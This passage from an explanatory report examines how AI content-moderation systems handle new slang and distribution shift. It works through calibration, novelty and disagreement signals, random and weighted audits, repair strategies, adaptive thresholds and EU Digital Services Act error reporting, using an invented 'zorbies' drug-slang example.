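Gains should be small in some cases, because Heng and Soh prove that ordinary confidence is already the best score if it equals the chance of being right for each post. Calibration on average doesn't guarantee that condition, as the zorbies example showed. The ratio could correct such errors, but only if the platform has labeled examples of them, and it has none for a word that dealers coined last week.

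### How well a text fits each label

LLaDA-Guard, the generative guard by Lek and colleagues, also uses a likelihood ratio, but it compares "unsafe" with "safe" instead of wrong with right. The system hides about 15% of the words in a text and has a language model guess them, once with the label "safe" visible and once with "unsafe". It repeats this with three random choices of hidden words. The score is

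s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

and the harm score is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A usual guard can reach its answer from one suspicious phrase, whereas this method makes every hidden word count.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 guards tested, at 0.0875. It came first on only one of the seven test sets, so its low average comes from avoiding very bad results. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, its ECE was 0.160, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 0.071.

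For routing, errors at high confidence matter more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lek and colleagues measured the share of all decisions that were wrong and made with over 90% confidence. They chart the rates without listing them, and report that LLaDA-Guard had a low rate and a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher. LLaDA-Guard's F1 was lower when they ran it as an ordinary guard that predicts only the label. They give no ECE for this version, so it's unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the method rather than from the underlying model and its training.

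The difference between the two fits doesn't measure novelty. Suppose two posts of the same length have these log-probabilities:

| Post | Fit to "safe" | Fit to "unsafe" | Difference | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday greeting | −20 | −23 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Zorbies post | −60 | −63 | −3 | 0.05 |

Both get a confidence of 0.95, although the zorbies post fits both labels badly. Lek and colleagues recognise that the labels can be ranked correctly even when both fit poorly, and they add a training term that rewards a good fit to the right label. A platform already running the system could use the better of the two fits as a novelty signal without extra computation. Lek and colleagues don't test this use, and rare names or misspellings would also lower the fit. The system needs six scoring passes per text, compared with one for an ordinary guard.

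### Disagreement between two versions of one post

A model that understands a post should treat a paraphrase or translation of it the same way. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested this in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, using 3,017 English statements about identity groups and versions of them that mix Tamil and English, as many bilingual users do. They trained a multilingual BERT classifier and set its thresholds on English, allowing statements that scored below 0.031 and flagging those above 0.80. Switching to the mixed version changed the outcome for about 27% of the statements.

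The researchers then compared two remedies for the mixed versions. The first sends every decision with confidence below 0.965 to review. The second runs both versions through the classifier and sends the statement to review if the outcomes differ.

| Version and rule | Hateful, allowed | Harmless, flagged | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
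| Mixed, low confidence reviewed | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, disagreements reviewed | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The disagreement rule let through less hate than the confidence rule and needed fewer reviews, but it flagged more harmless statements. These figures measure outcomes rather than calibration. They still show that unfamiliar language can push scores into the review band, since 63.7% of the statements entirely in Tamil went to review.

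The test favoured the disagreement rule because the researchers had generated the mixed text from the English originals, which gave the rule a perfect translation to compare with. A platform would have to produce the second version itself, and the researchers did not measure what that would cost or what errors it would introduce.

For new slang, it's unclear what the second version should be. A translation tool would probably copy "zorbies" unchanged, so the classifier would make the same mistake twice. Replacing the unknown word with "toys" in one version and "pills" in another would produce different predictions, but this would happen with almost every product the model doesn't know.

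### An explicit "cannot tell"

A yes-or-no format forces a model to choose even when the post or the policy doesn't provide a clear answer. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, allowed four answers: yes, no, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. A blurred video would fit "inconclusive evidence", and the platform could pass it to a senior reviewer. A fainting challenge that no rule mentions would fit "inconclusive definition", and the platform could send it to the people who write the policy.

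The extra answers cost almost nothing, but models used them for fewer than 5% of items. A model that mistakes zorbies for toys is unlikely to choose one of these answers. Bachar and colleagues therefore used them as only one input to a second, much smaller model that predicts whether the language model's answer is right. The other inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers and the language model's stated confidence. The smaller model is a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. The platform sends an item to a person when the predicted chance of a correct answer is too low.

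The method was tested on OpenAI Moderation's texts and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the reported cost of errors and reviews for some of the language models with that of the best of three simple confidence measures.

| Language model and data | Trust every answer | Best confidence rule | Error-predicting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, text | $127 | $132 | $38 |
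| gpt-4o, text | $127 | $74 | $51 |
| Qwen3-14B, text | $127 | $98 | $56 |
| gpt-4o-mini, video | $42 | $37 | $22 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite, video | $42 | $80 | $45 |
| Qwen3-32B, video | $42 | $47 | $47 |

On text, the reported cost fell for all seven language models tested. It fell most for gpt-4o-mini, from $132 to $38. The formula exaggerates this saving because, for each error a reviewer catches, it adds the price of the review but subtracts the damage avoided, which was never included in the total.

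On the test set, gpt-4o-mini made 150 errors, and trusting every answer cost $127, or about $0.85 per error. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or $0.54. The published F1 scores imply that the error-predicting model caught about 105 errors with 148 reviews, while the best confidence rule caught about 117 with 331 reviews. Adding the costs of the remaining errors and the reviews gives roughly $118 for the error-predicting model and $207 for the confidence rule. The error-predicting model is therefore much better than the confidence rule, since it finds nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews, but at these prices it is only slightly cheaper than no review at all.

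The results for error ranking were similarly mixed. On text, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for gpt-4o-mini but stayed at about 0.91 for gpt-4o. On the videos, it rose for three of the nine language models and fell for the other six, in most cases only slightly. The largest drop was from 0.75 to 0.68, for gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

The researchers trained the error-predicting model on about 3,500 text and 800 video samples, all labelled and drawn from the same datasets they tested it on, so it could learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong on that material. The experiment doesn't show whether it would detect errors on new slang, where the language model's probabilities and stated confidence may look the same as for a correct answer.

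Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the language models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and harmed calibration, so they left it out of their main results. This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that a model's final answer mostly copies the conclusion of its reasoning.

### Contested posts and costly mistakes

People may disagree about a post even when nothing in it is new. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) separates this disagreement from the risk that a decision will have bad consequences. He tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 news comments, each with a known share of raters who found it toxic.

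The model's own confidence was useless for finding the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Low confidence ranked a divisive comment above another one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Yadav then asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or obscene, and measured how undecided each answer was:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

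This uncertainty score is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. The average score over the six answers ranked divisive comments above others 75% of the time. On hate speech data from another platform, the figure fell to 52%, so the questions need to match whatever people disagree about. Three further questions, on sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, also reached only 52%.

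The result was reversed when the goal was to reduce the total penalty from errors and reviews. Yadav assumed a penalty of 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. Choosing comments for review by the model's own confidence gave an average penalty of 0.504 across levels of review, compared with 0.542 for the six-question measure and 0.546 for random choice. Reviewing the most divisive comments doesn't reduce the penalty, because if half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as a review. Review reduces the penalty most when one rater in six calls a comment toxic, because leaving it up and removing it then both have an expected penalty of about 0.83.

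That success was partly luck. The model was so overconfident that only 24% of raters judged comments with a harm score of 0.5 to be harmful, close to the one in six at which review is most useful. After recalibration, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 for review did slightly worse than choosing at random. Yadav therefore recommends using calibrated scores to calculate the expected loss from the automatic decision directly.

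That calculation doesn't detect novelty, and its result is only as accurate as the harm score. If a zorbies post has a harm score of 0.03, the expected cost of leaving it up is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. This is less than the 0.5 cost of a review, so the platform would not review the post. But the post is harmful, so the actual cost of leaving it up is 5.

### Coded words that look familiar

Dealers can defeat all these signals by choosing an ordinary word. "Pancakes for sale, message me" lies close to thousands of harmless posts, several models will agree on it, and a translation will keep its innocent meaning. Heng and Soh assume that the inputs change while the meaning of the labels stays the same, so their tests don't cover new meanings such as the coded use of "pancakes".

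Coded posts often contain a clue, such as a price that makes no sense for pancakes. Language models found more than half of the opioid tweets in the Pokémon experiment from context alone. A signal that compares whole posts might detect an odd combination of ordinary words, but sellers can leave out the price. The remaining evidence is then outside the text, such as the seller's account, a photograph or a sudden rise in the number of people offering "pancakes".

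### Dialects and minority languages

Novelty signals measure how different a post is from the training data, so they also flag posts by people whom the training data represent poorly. A harmless joke in a regional dialect may differ more from the training posts than a drug advertisement in standard English does.

The Tamil-English study suggests how large the burden could be, although its two-threshold system used harm scores rather than a novelty signal. Among harmless statements that the classifier allowed in English, 34% went to review in the mixed version and 1.5% were flagged, including the mixed version of "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group". If 2,000 of a platform's 100,000 daily posts were harmless mixed-language posts of this kind, about 680 would go to review, more than all the zorbies advertisements. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that the extra scrutiny and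 delay may fall on communities that mix languages more often.

Review may still be better for these users than an automatic decision. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring toxicity models, cites evidence that abusive-language classifiers flag dialect and identity-related language too often. In the Tamil-English test, reviewing disagreements cut the share of harmless statements that were flagged from 10.4% to 4.6%. Whether users benefit depends on how long they wait, whether the post stays visible in the meantime, and whether the reviewer can read the language.

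A platform could reduce the burden by comparing each post with others in the same language or dialect. A Tamil-English joke would then look ordinary, while a new drug word in Tamil-English could still stand out. The platform would need enough posts from each community to know what is usual there, and the smallest communities have the fewest posts.

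## Finding and correcting the errors after deployment

A coded word such as "pancakes" can get past both a confidence threshold and a novelty signal. A random audit can still catch it, because the platform draws posts at random from those the system decided alone, whatever their scores, and people label them. These labels show how many errors are missing from the platform's other figures, and most repairs depend on them.

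### How many posts to audit

If an audit of 3,000 automatically allowed posts finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.1%, because at a true rate of 0.1% the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. For any large audit of *n* posts without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

On the invented platform, an audit of 3,000 allowed posts would find about 15 misses on the first day and 31 on the second, when the 500 zorbies advertisements arrive. The first count would typically vary by about 4 in either direction by chance, so the increase would stand out. An audit of 600 posts would find about 3 misses on the first day and 6 on the second, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

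Rarer terms need far larger audits. If dealers post only 10 zorbies advertisements a day, these advertisements make up 1 post in 10,000. The chance that *n* random posts include at least one is 1 − 0.9999^n, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 posts. The platform's reviewers read 5,000 posts a day, so they would need six days to read that many if they did nothing else. Reviewers must also understand the posts, and the professional moderators in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study recognised 38% of the risks in youth slang. At that rate, the audit would need about 79,000 posts for a 95% chance that a reviewer recognises at least one advertisement.

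Once a reviewer understands "zorbies" from one post, though, a text search can find every other post with the word, including those the system allowed weeks ago. Searching is less useful when the slang reuses a common word such as "pancakes", because it would mostly return posts about breakfast.

Reviewers also distort an audit when they call harmless posts harmful. If they do this with 1% of harmless posts, an audit of 3,000 posts produces about 30 false misses, as many as the real ones on the second day. A second reviewer should therefore check each post the first one calls harmful. Hiding the model's score from both reviewers may also help, since it could influence them.

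### Sampling more heavily from suspicious posts

A platform can find more errors with the same number of reviews by focusing on posts that contain a word that was rare until recently, spread unusually fast or attract user reports. Suppose 2,000 of the 94,500 posts allowed on the second day meet at least one of these conditions, including 400 of the 500 zorbies advertisements and 20 other misses. The table compares three ways to allocate 3,000 reviews.

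| Posts audited | Zorbies posts found | Typical error in the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 16 | 170 |
| 1,000 suspicious, 2,000 others | 202 | 160 |
| 2,000 suspicious, 1,000 others | 401 | 220 |

The sample now contains too many suspicious posts, so its raw miss rate is misleading. In the audit with 1,000 suspicious posts, reviewers would find about 222 misses among 3,000 posts, or 7.4%, while the true rate is 1.0%. Weights correct this. The audit covers half of the suspicious posts, so each one counts as 2. It covers one in 46.25 of the others, so each of those counts as 46.25:

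210 × 2 + 11.9 × 46.25 ≈ 970

That is the true number of misses. The estimate varies from one audit to the next, but it has no systematic bias.

Assigning even more reviews to suspicious posts finds more advertisements but makes the overall estimate less precise, because more than half of the misses are among the other posts and few reviews remain for them. The weights also require every post to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a platform that audits only reported posts cannot use those audits to estimate how many errors went unreported.

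### Matching the repair to the change

Audit labels can support several repairs, and each suits a different kind of shift.

| Repair | Suits | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting scores for a new share of harm | More or fewer harmful posts that look the same as before | An estimate of the new share |
| Recalibrating | Scores that are too high or too low for all kinds of post | Fresh labels from the current stream |
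| Moving thresholds | A change in the cost of errors or the number of reviewers | A decision about costs |
| Retraining | New words, meanings and harms | Labeled examples, including harmless lookalikes |
| Adding a definition | A new word or meaning, if the model reads instructions | Somebody who has noticed it |
| Rewriting the policy | A new harm or a changed rule, if the model reads the policy | A decision about what to ban |

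When the share of posts that are harmful changes, multiplying the odds of every score by the same factor can correct for the change, and this requires few labels. A random sample of 500 posts from the whole stream would contain about 5 harmful posts if the share were 1%, and about 40 if it were 8%. The labels can also show whether this correction is appropriate. If an unusual number of those 40 posts have scores near zero, harmful posts no longer look the way they did, and multiplying the odds will not be enough.

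Recalibration makes the scores correct on average but doesn't separate posts that share a score. Suppose 2,000 ordinary posts have a harm score of 0.03, and 60 of them are harmful. The 500 zorbies advertisements have the same score, which makes 560 harmful posts out of 2,500, so recalibration raises the score of all 2,500 from 0.03 to 0.22. They all then go to reviewers, who catch the advertisements but also read 1,940 harmless posts, and the queue grows by half. If the dealers switch to another word next week, the corrected score will be too high. Recalibration works better when a new version of the model gives inflated scores to every kind of post. Lowering the automatic-allow threshold would send reviewers the same advertisements, along with a similar number of harmless posts.

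Retraining can teach the model the new word. The 202 advertisements from the targeted audit would be a useful start, but the training data also need harmless posts that contain the word, such as warnings from parents, or the model may flag every mention. For "pancakes", the platform needs examples of both coded and ordinary uses. If a rule has changed, people must relabel the old examples before retraining. Retraining also changes the scores of all other posts, so the platform has to recheck calibration and thresholds on labeled posts kept out of training.

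Giving the model a definition works faster, if the model can use it. In the study by Cui and colleagues, web search combined with training on similar terms helped a small model recognise new Chinese slang. Definitions are less decisive for symbols that also have an ordinary use. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. Adding this coded meaning to the instructions might help a model recognise the post, but the model would still need the number and the video to distinguish it from an ordinary post about a packed lunch.

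### A labeler built in about an hour

Some of the people who argue for rewriting policies instead of retraining models sell the tools for doing so. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes a labeler that blocks requests for an AI system to undress or sexualise real people. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which makes the labeler. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been producing such images in large numbers, so an operator would have needed a rule quickly.

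Willner described what he wanted to catch and gave the system real examples from X. It produced a solid first draft in 30 minutes, and he spent another 30 refining difficult cases. He says the labeler handles direct requests, euphemisms such as "reveal what's hidden", hypothetical questions and requests in several languages. It ignores requests for new images of fictional characters.

The labeler runs on CoPE, an openly available model with 9 billion parameters that receives the policy along with each text. Willner says CoPE follows the written policy, while even the most advanced general models tend to label text in line with their own safety training. When a rule changes, editing the policy avoids the relabeling that a conventional classifier needs, which used to take weeks or months.

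The account is good evidence that someone can draft a working labeler quickly, but weak evidence of the labeler's accuracy. Willner reports that it "performs well" on the examples from X, but gives no error rates or confidence scores. He had not tested it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. A realistic test would also need to consist mostly of harmless requests. If one request in 200 asks to undress somebody and the labeler wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about two false alarms for every correct flag, even if it catches every real one.

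This was also an easy case in some respects. Willner writes that the requests follow distinctive patterns and that users were not trying hard to disguise them. Drug dealers, by contrast, do try to disguise what they post. The hour also excludes the time before anyone recognised the problem, and he spent longer finding examples with another AI tool than drafting the policy. He acknowledges that the approach suits rules that people can reasonably agree on, and that performance across languages is still hard to confirm.

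### Choosing which posts to label

Labels are expensive, so in active learning people label only the items expected to be most useful. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea to selective prediction under distribution shift. The paper found that one common method, labeling the items a model is least sure about, makes the model more accurate but leaves it overconfident. Another, labeling a varied selection, avoids the overconfidence but gives lower accuracy.

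ASPEST starts with five copies of a model trained on the old data and averages their predictions at several points during further training. It then repeats three steps, ten times by default:

1. People label the items with the smallest gap between the two highest average probabilities.
2. The models train on these labels and on the old data.
3. The models train on a sample of their own predictions with an average confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1.

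In the last step, the models learn to output the average probability, such as 0.93, instead of 1. This limits the overconfidence that training on wrong predictions would otherwise cause.

A model trained on handwritten digits recognised only 24.7% of digits in photographs of house numbers. With 1,000 labels, ASPEST could classify 94.9% of the photographs at 90% accuracy. The gain was much smaller on Amazon product reviews, the only text dataset among the six. The table shows the results with 500 labels.

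| Models and choice of labels | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, random items | 13.7% |
| Five models, random items | 34.4% |
| Five models, smallest gap | 33.4% |
| Five models, lowest confidence | 35.1% |
| ASPEST | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using five models, although the single model's coverage varied widely between runs. Choosing items by the smallest gap did no better than choosing at random, so ASPEST's further gain must come mainly from its other steps. Averaging models barely improved error ranking in the study by Kivlichan and colleagues, so the benefit of using five models may not carry over to toxic comments. The ASPEST results are relevant to confidence because coverage at a fixed accuracy depends partly on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

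Like other forms of active learning that favour uncertain items, ASPEST would not select the zorbies posts for labelling. Worse, the models' confidence of 0.97 makes the posts eligible for the last step, so the models could train on these advertisements labelled as 97% likely to be harmless. A platform could avoid this by reserving some labels for random posts. Chen and colleagues also assume that all the new items are available in advance, and leave continuous streams to future work.

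In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) propose that a model abstain when its confidence score is unreliable, even if the score is high. They alter the training data and train a second model to reject inputs on which the first model's confidence no longer matches how often the outcome occurs. The method reduced a measure of calibration error by 18–25% compared with simpler rules, such as rejecting low-confidence items. They tested it on images and lung cancer risk, not on text.

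A platform could simulate new slang by replacing known drug names in labeled posts with invented words, much as Carpenter and colleagues did with Pokémon names. The second model could then learn that confidence is unreliable when an unfamiliar word follows a typical sales phrase. This wouldn't require real examples of future slang, but it would help only if the simulated changes resembled the real ones, which Fisch and colleagues say they can't guarantee.

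### Thresholds that follow observed errors

Conformal methods use labeled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level on similar data. Adaptive versions keep moving the threshold as errors occur. In a simplified version for moderation, *c* is the confidence above which the system decides alone, α is the acceptable share of errors and γ sets the size of each adjustment:

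new c = c + γ × (error − α)

The error is 1 if the system decided on a post on its own and got it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.01 and γ at 0.005, an error of 1 raises *c* by 0.00495, and an error of 0 lowers it by 0.00005. These changes cancel out when one post in 100 has an error of 1.

The appeal of this rule is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how the posts change. Adding up all the adjustments over *T* posts gives

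average error rate − α = (final c − starting c) / (γ × T)

Once the threshold exceeds 1, people review every post and automatic errors stop, so the threshold can't rise much further. If *c* starts at 0.9, the error rate over 100,000 posts can therefore exceed 1% by at most about 0.02 percentage points.

But the calculation assumes that the platform soon learns whether each automatic decision was right, and the platform gets no label for a post that the system allowed without review. If the platform counts every unlabeled decision as correct, the threshold falls with every post. Starting at 0.9, it reaches 0.5 after 8,000 posts, and the system then decides every post without human review.

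Random audits can supply the missing labels, but more slowly. If people check 3,000 of the invented platform's 95,500 automatic decisions, each error they find represents about 32 errors. Counting it 32 times would raise the threshold by 0.16 in a single step. The platform would therefore need a much smaller γ, which would make the threshold slower to respond to a new term.

Even with complete labels, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A rate of 1% on the second day allows 1,005 errors, which could include all 500 zorbies advertisements. Any rise in the threshold also applies to every kind of post.

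### What platforms must publish about errors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies that they must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", separately for each type of moderation system. Recall is the share of violating content that the system catches. The largest platforms must also give figures for each official EU language and publish a report every six months, within two months of the end of each period.

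The instructions do not ask for separate figures on new terms or newly recognised harms, or for any measure of calibration. Errors on a word coined in July 2026 would be mixed in with six months of other content in a report due by the end of February 2027. The instructions suggest further indicators that platforms may describe, including the false omission rate, which in moderation is the share of allowed posts that break a rule. Platforms can estimate this rate directly by auditing a random sample of allowed posts. The instructions also encourage platforms to describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories, and a platform could use that field to report on new terms and harms.

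Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first reports under these rules, for the second half of 2025. The last column below is a check on them. If all three figures describe the same items, and *v* is the share of those items that break a rule, then

1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
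|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

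The platforms evidently measured different things. TikTok removes about one video in 200, so a sample in which 96% of items break a rule can't represent its uploads. TikTok's recall of 0.938 also matches the 93.8% of violating content that it said its automated systems had acted on without human review. If the two are the same number, recall here means the automated share of the violations that TikTok found, and a coded advertisement that nobody noticed would not count as a miss.

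Facebook's figures look more like an estimate for ordinary posts, and they imply that its systems missed nearly half of the violating content. YouTube's recall implies that its automated systems caught about one violating item in 670. Their accuracy is still 98.9%, but a system that never flagged anything would score the same on those items. YouTube may have defined recall differently, so the recall figure doesn't prove that its moderation failed.

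The breakdown by language is incomplete too. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent bodies settling disputes under the Act overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved cases. This is not an error rate for all moderation decisions, because users choose which decisions to contest and will mostly choose those that seem wrong to them.

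### Outside checks on language models

Meta's claim that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers comes from internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody has verified the results independently.

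Outside groups can count complaints. According to Infobae, Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These figures cover only the incidents that one organisation managed to document, and they don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The rise could partly reflect more people knowing where to complain.

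Aswad and the other co-chairs of the Oversight Board called for regular audits of how the systems actually perform, with people involved in retraining. They also urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. These were early comments on Meta's March 2026 plans, not the findings of a study.

The Board has since begun such a study, which it announced on 1 October in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board also asked the public how companies should route content, when they should pass it to people, and how they should test and audit the models. It had apparently not published its report by late November 2026. An earlier Oversight Board report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), examined how well AI models protect free expression. Engadget's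 *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* describes that subject as not directly related to social media moderation.
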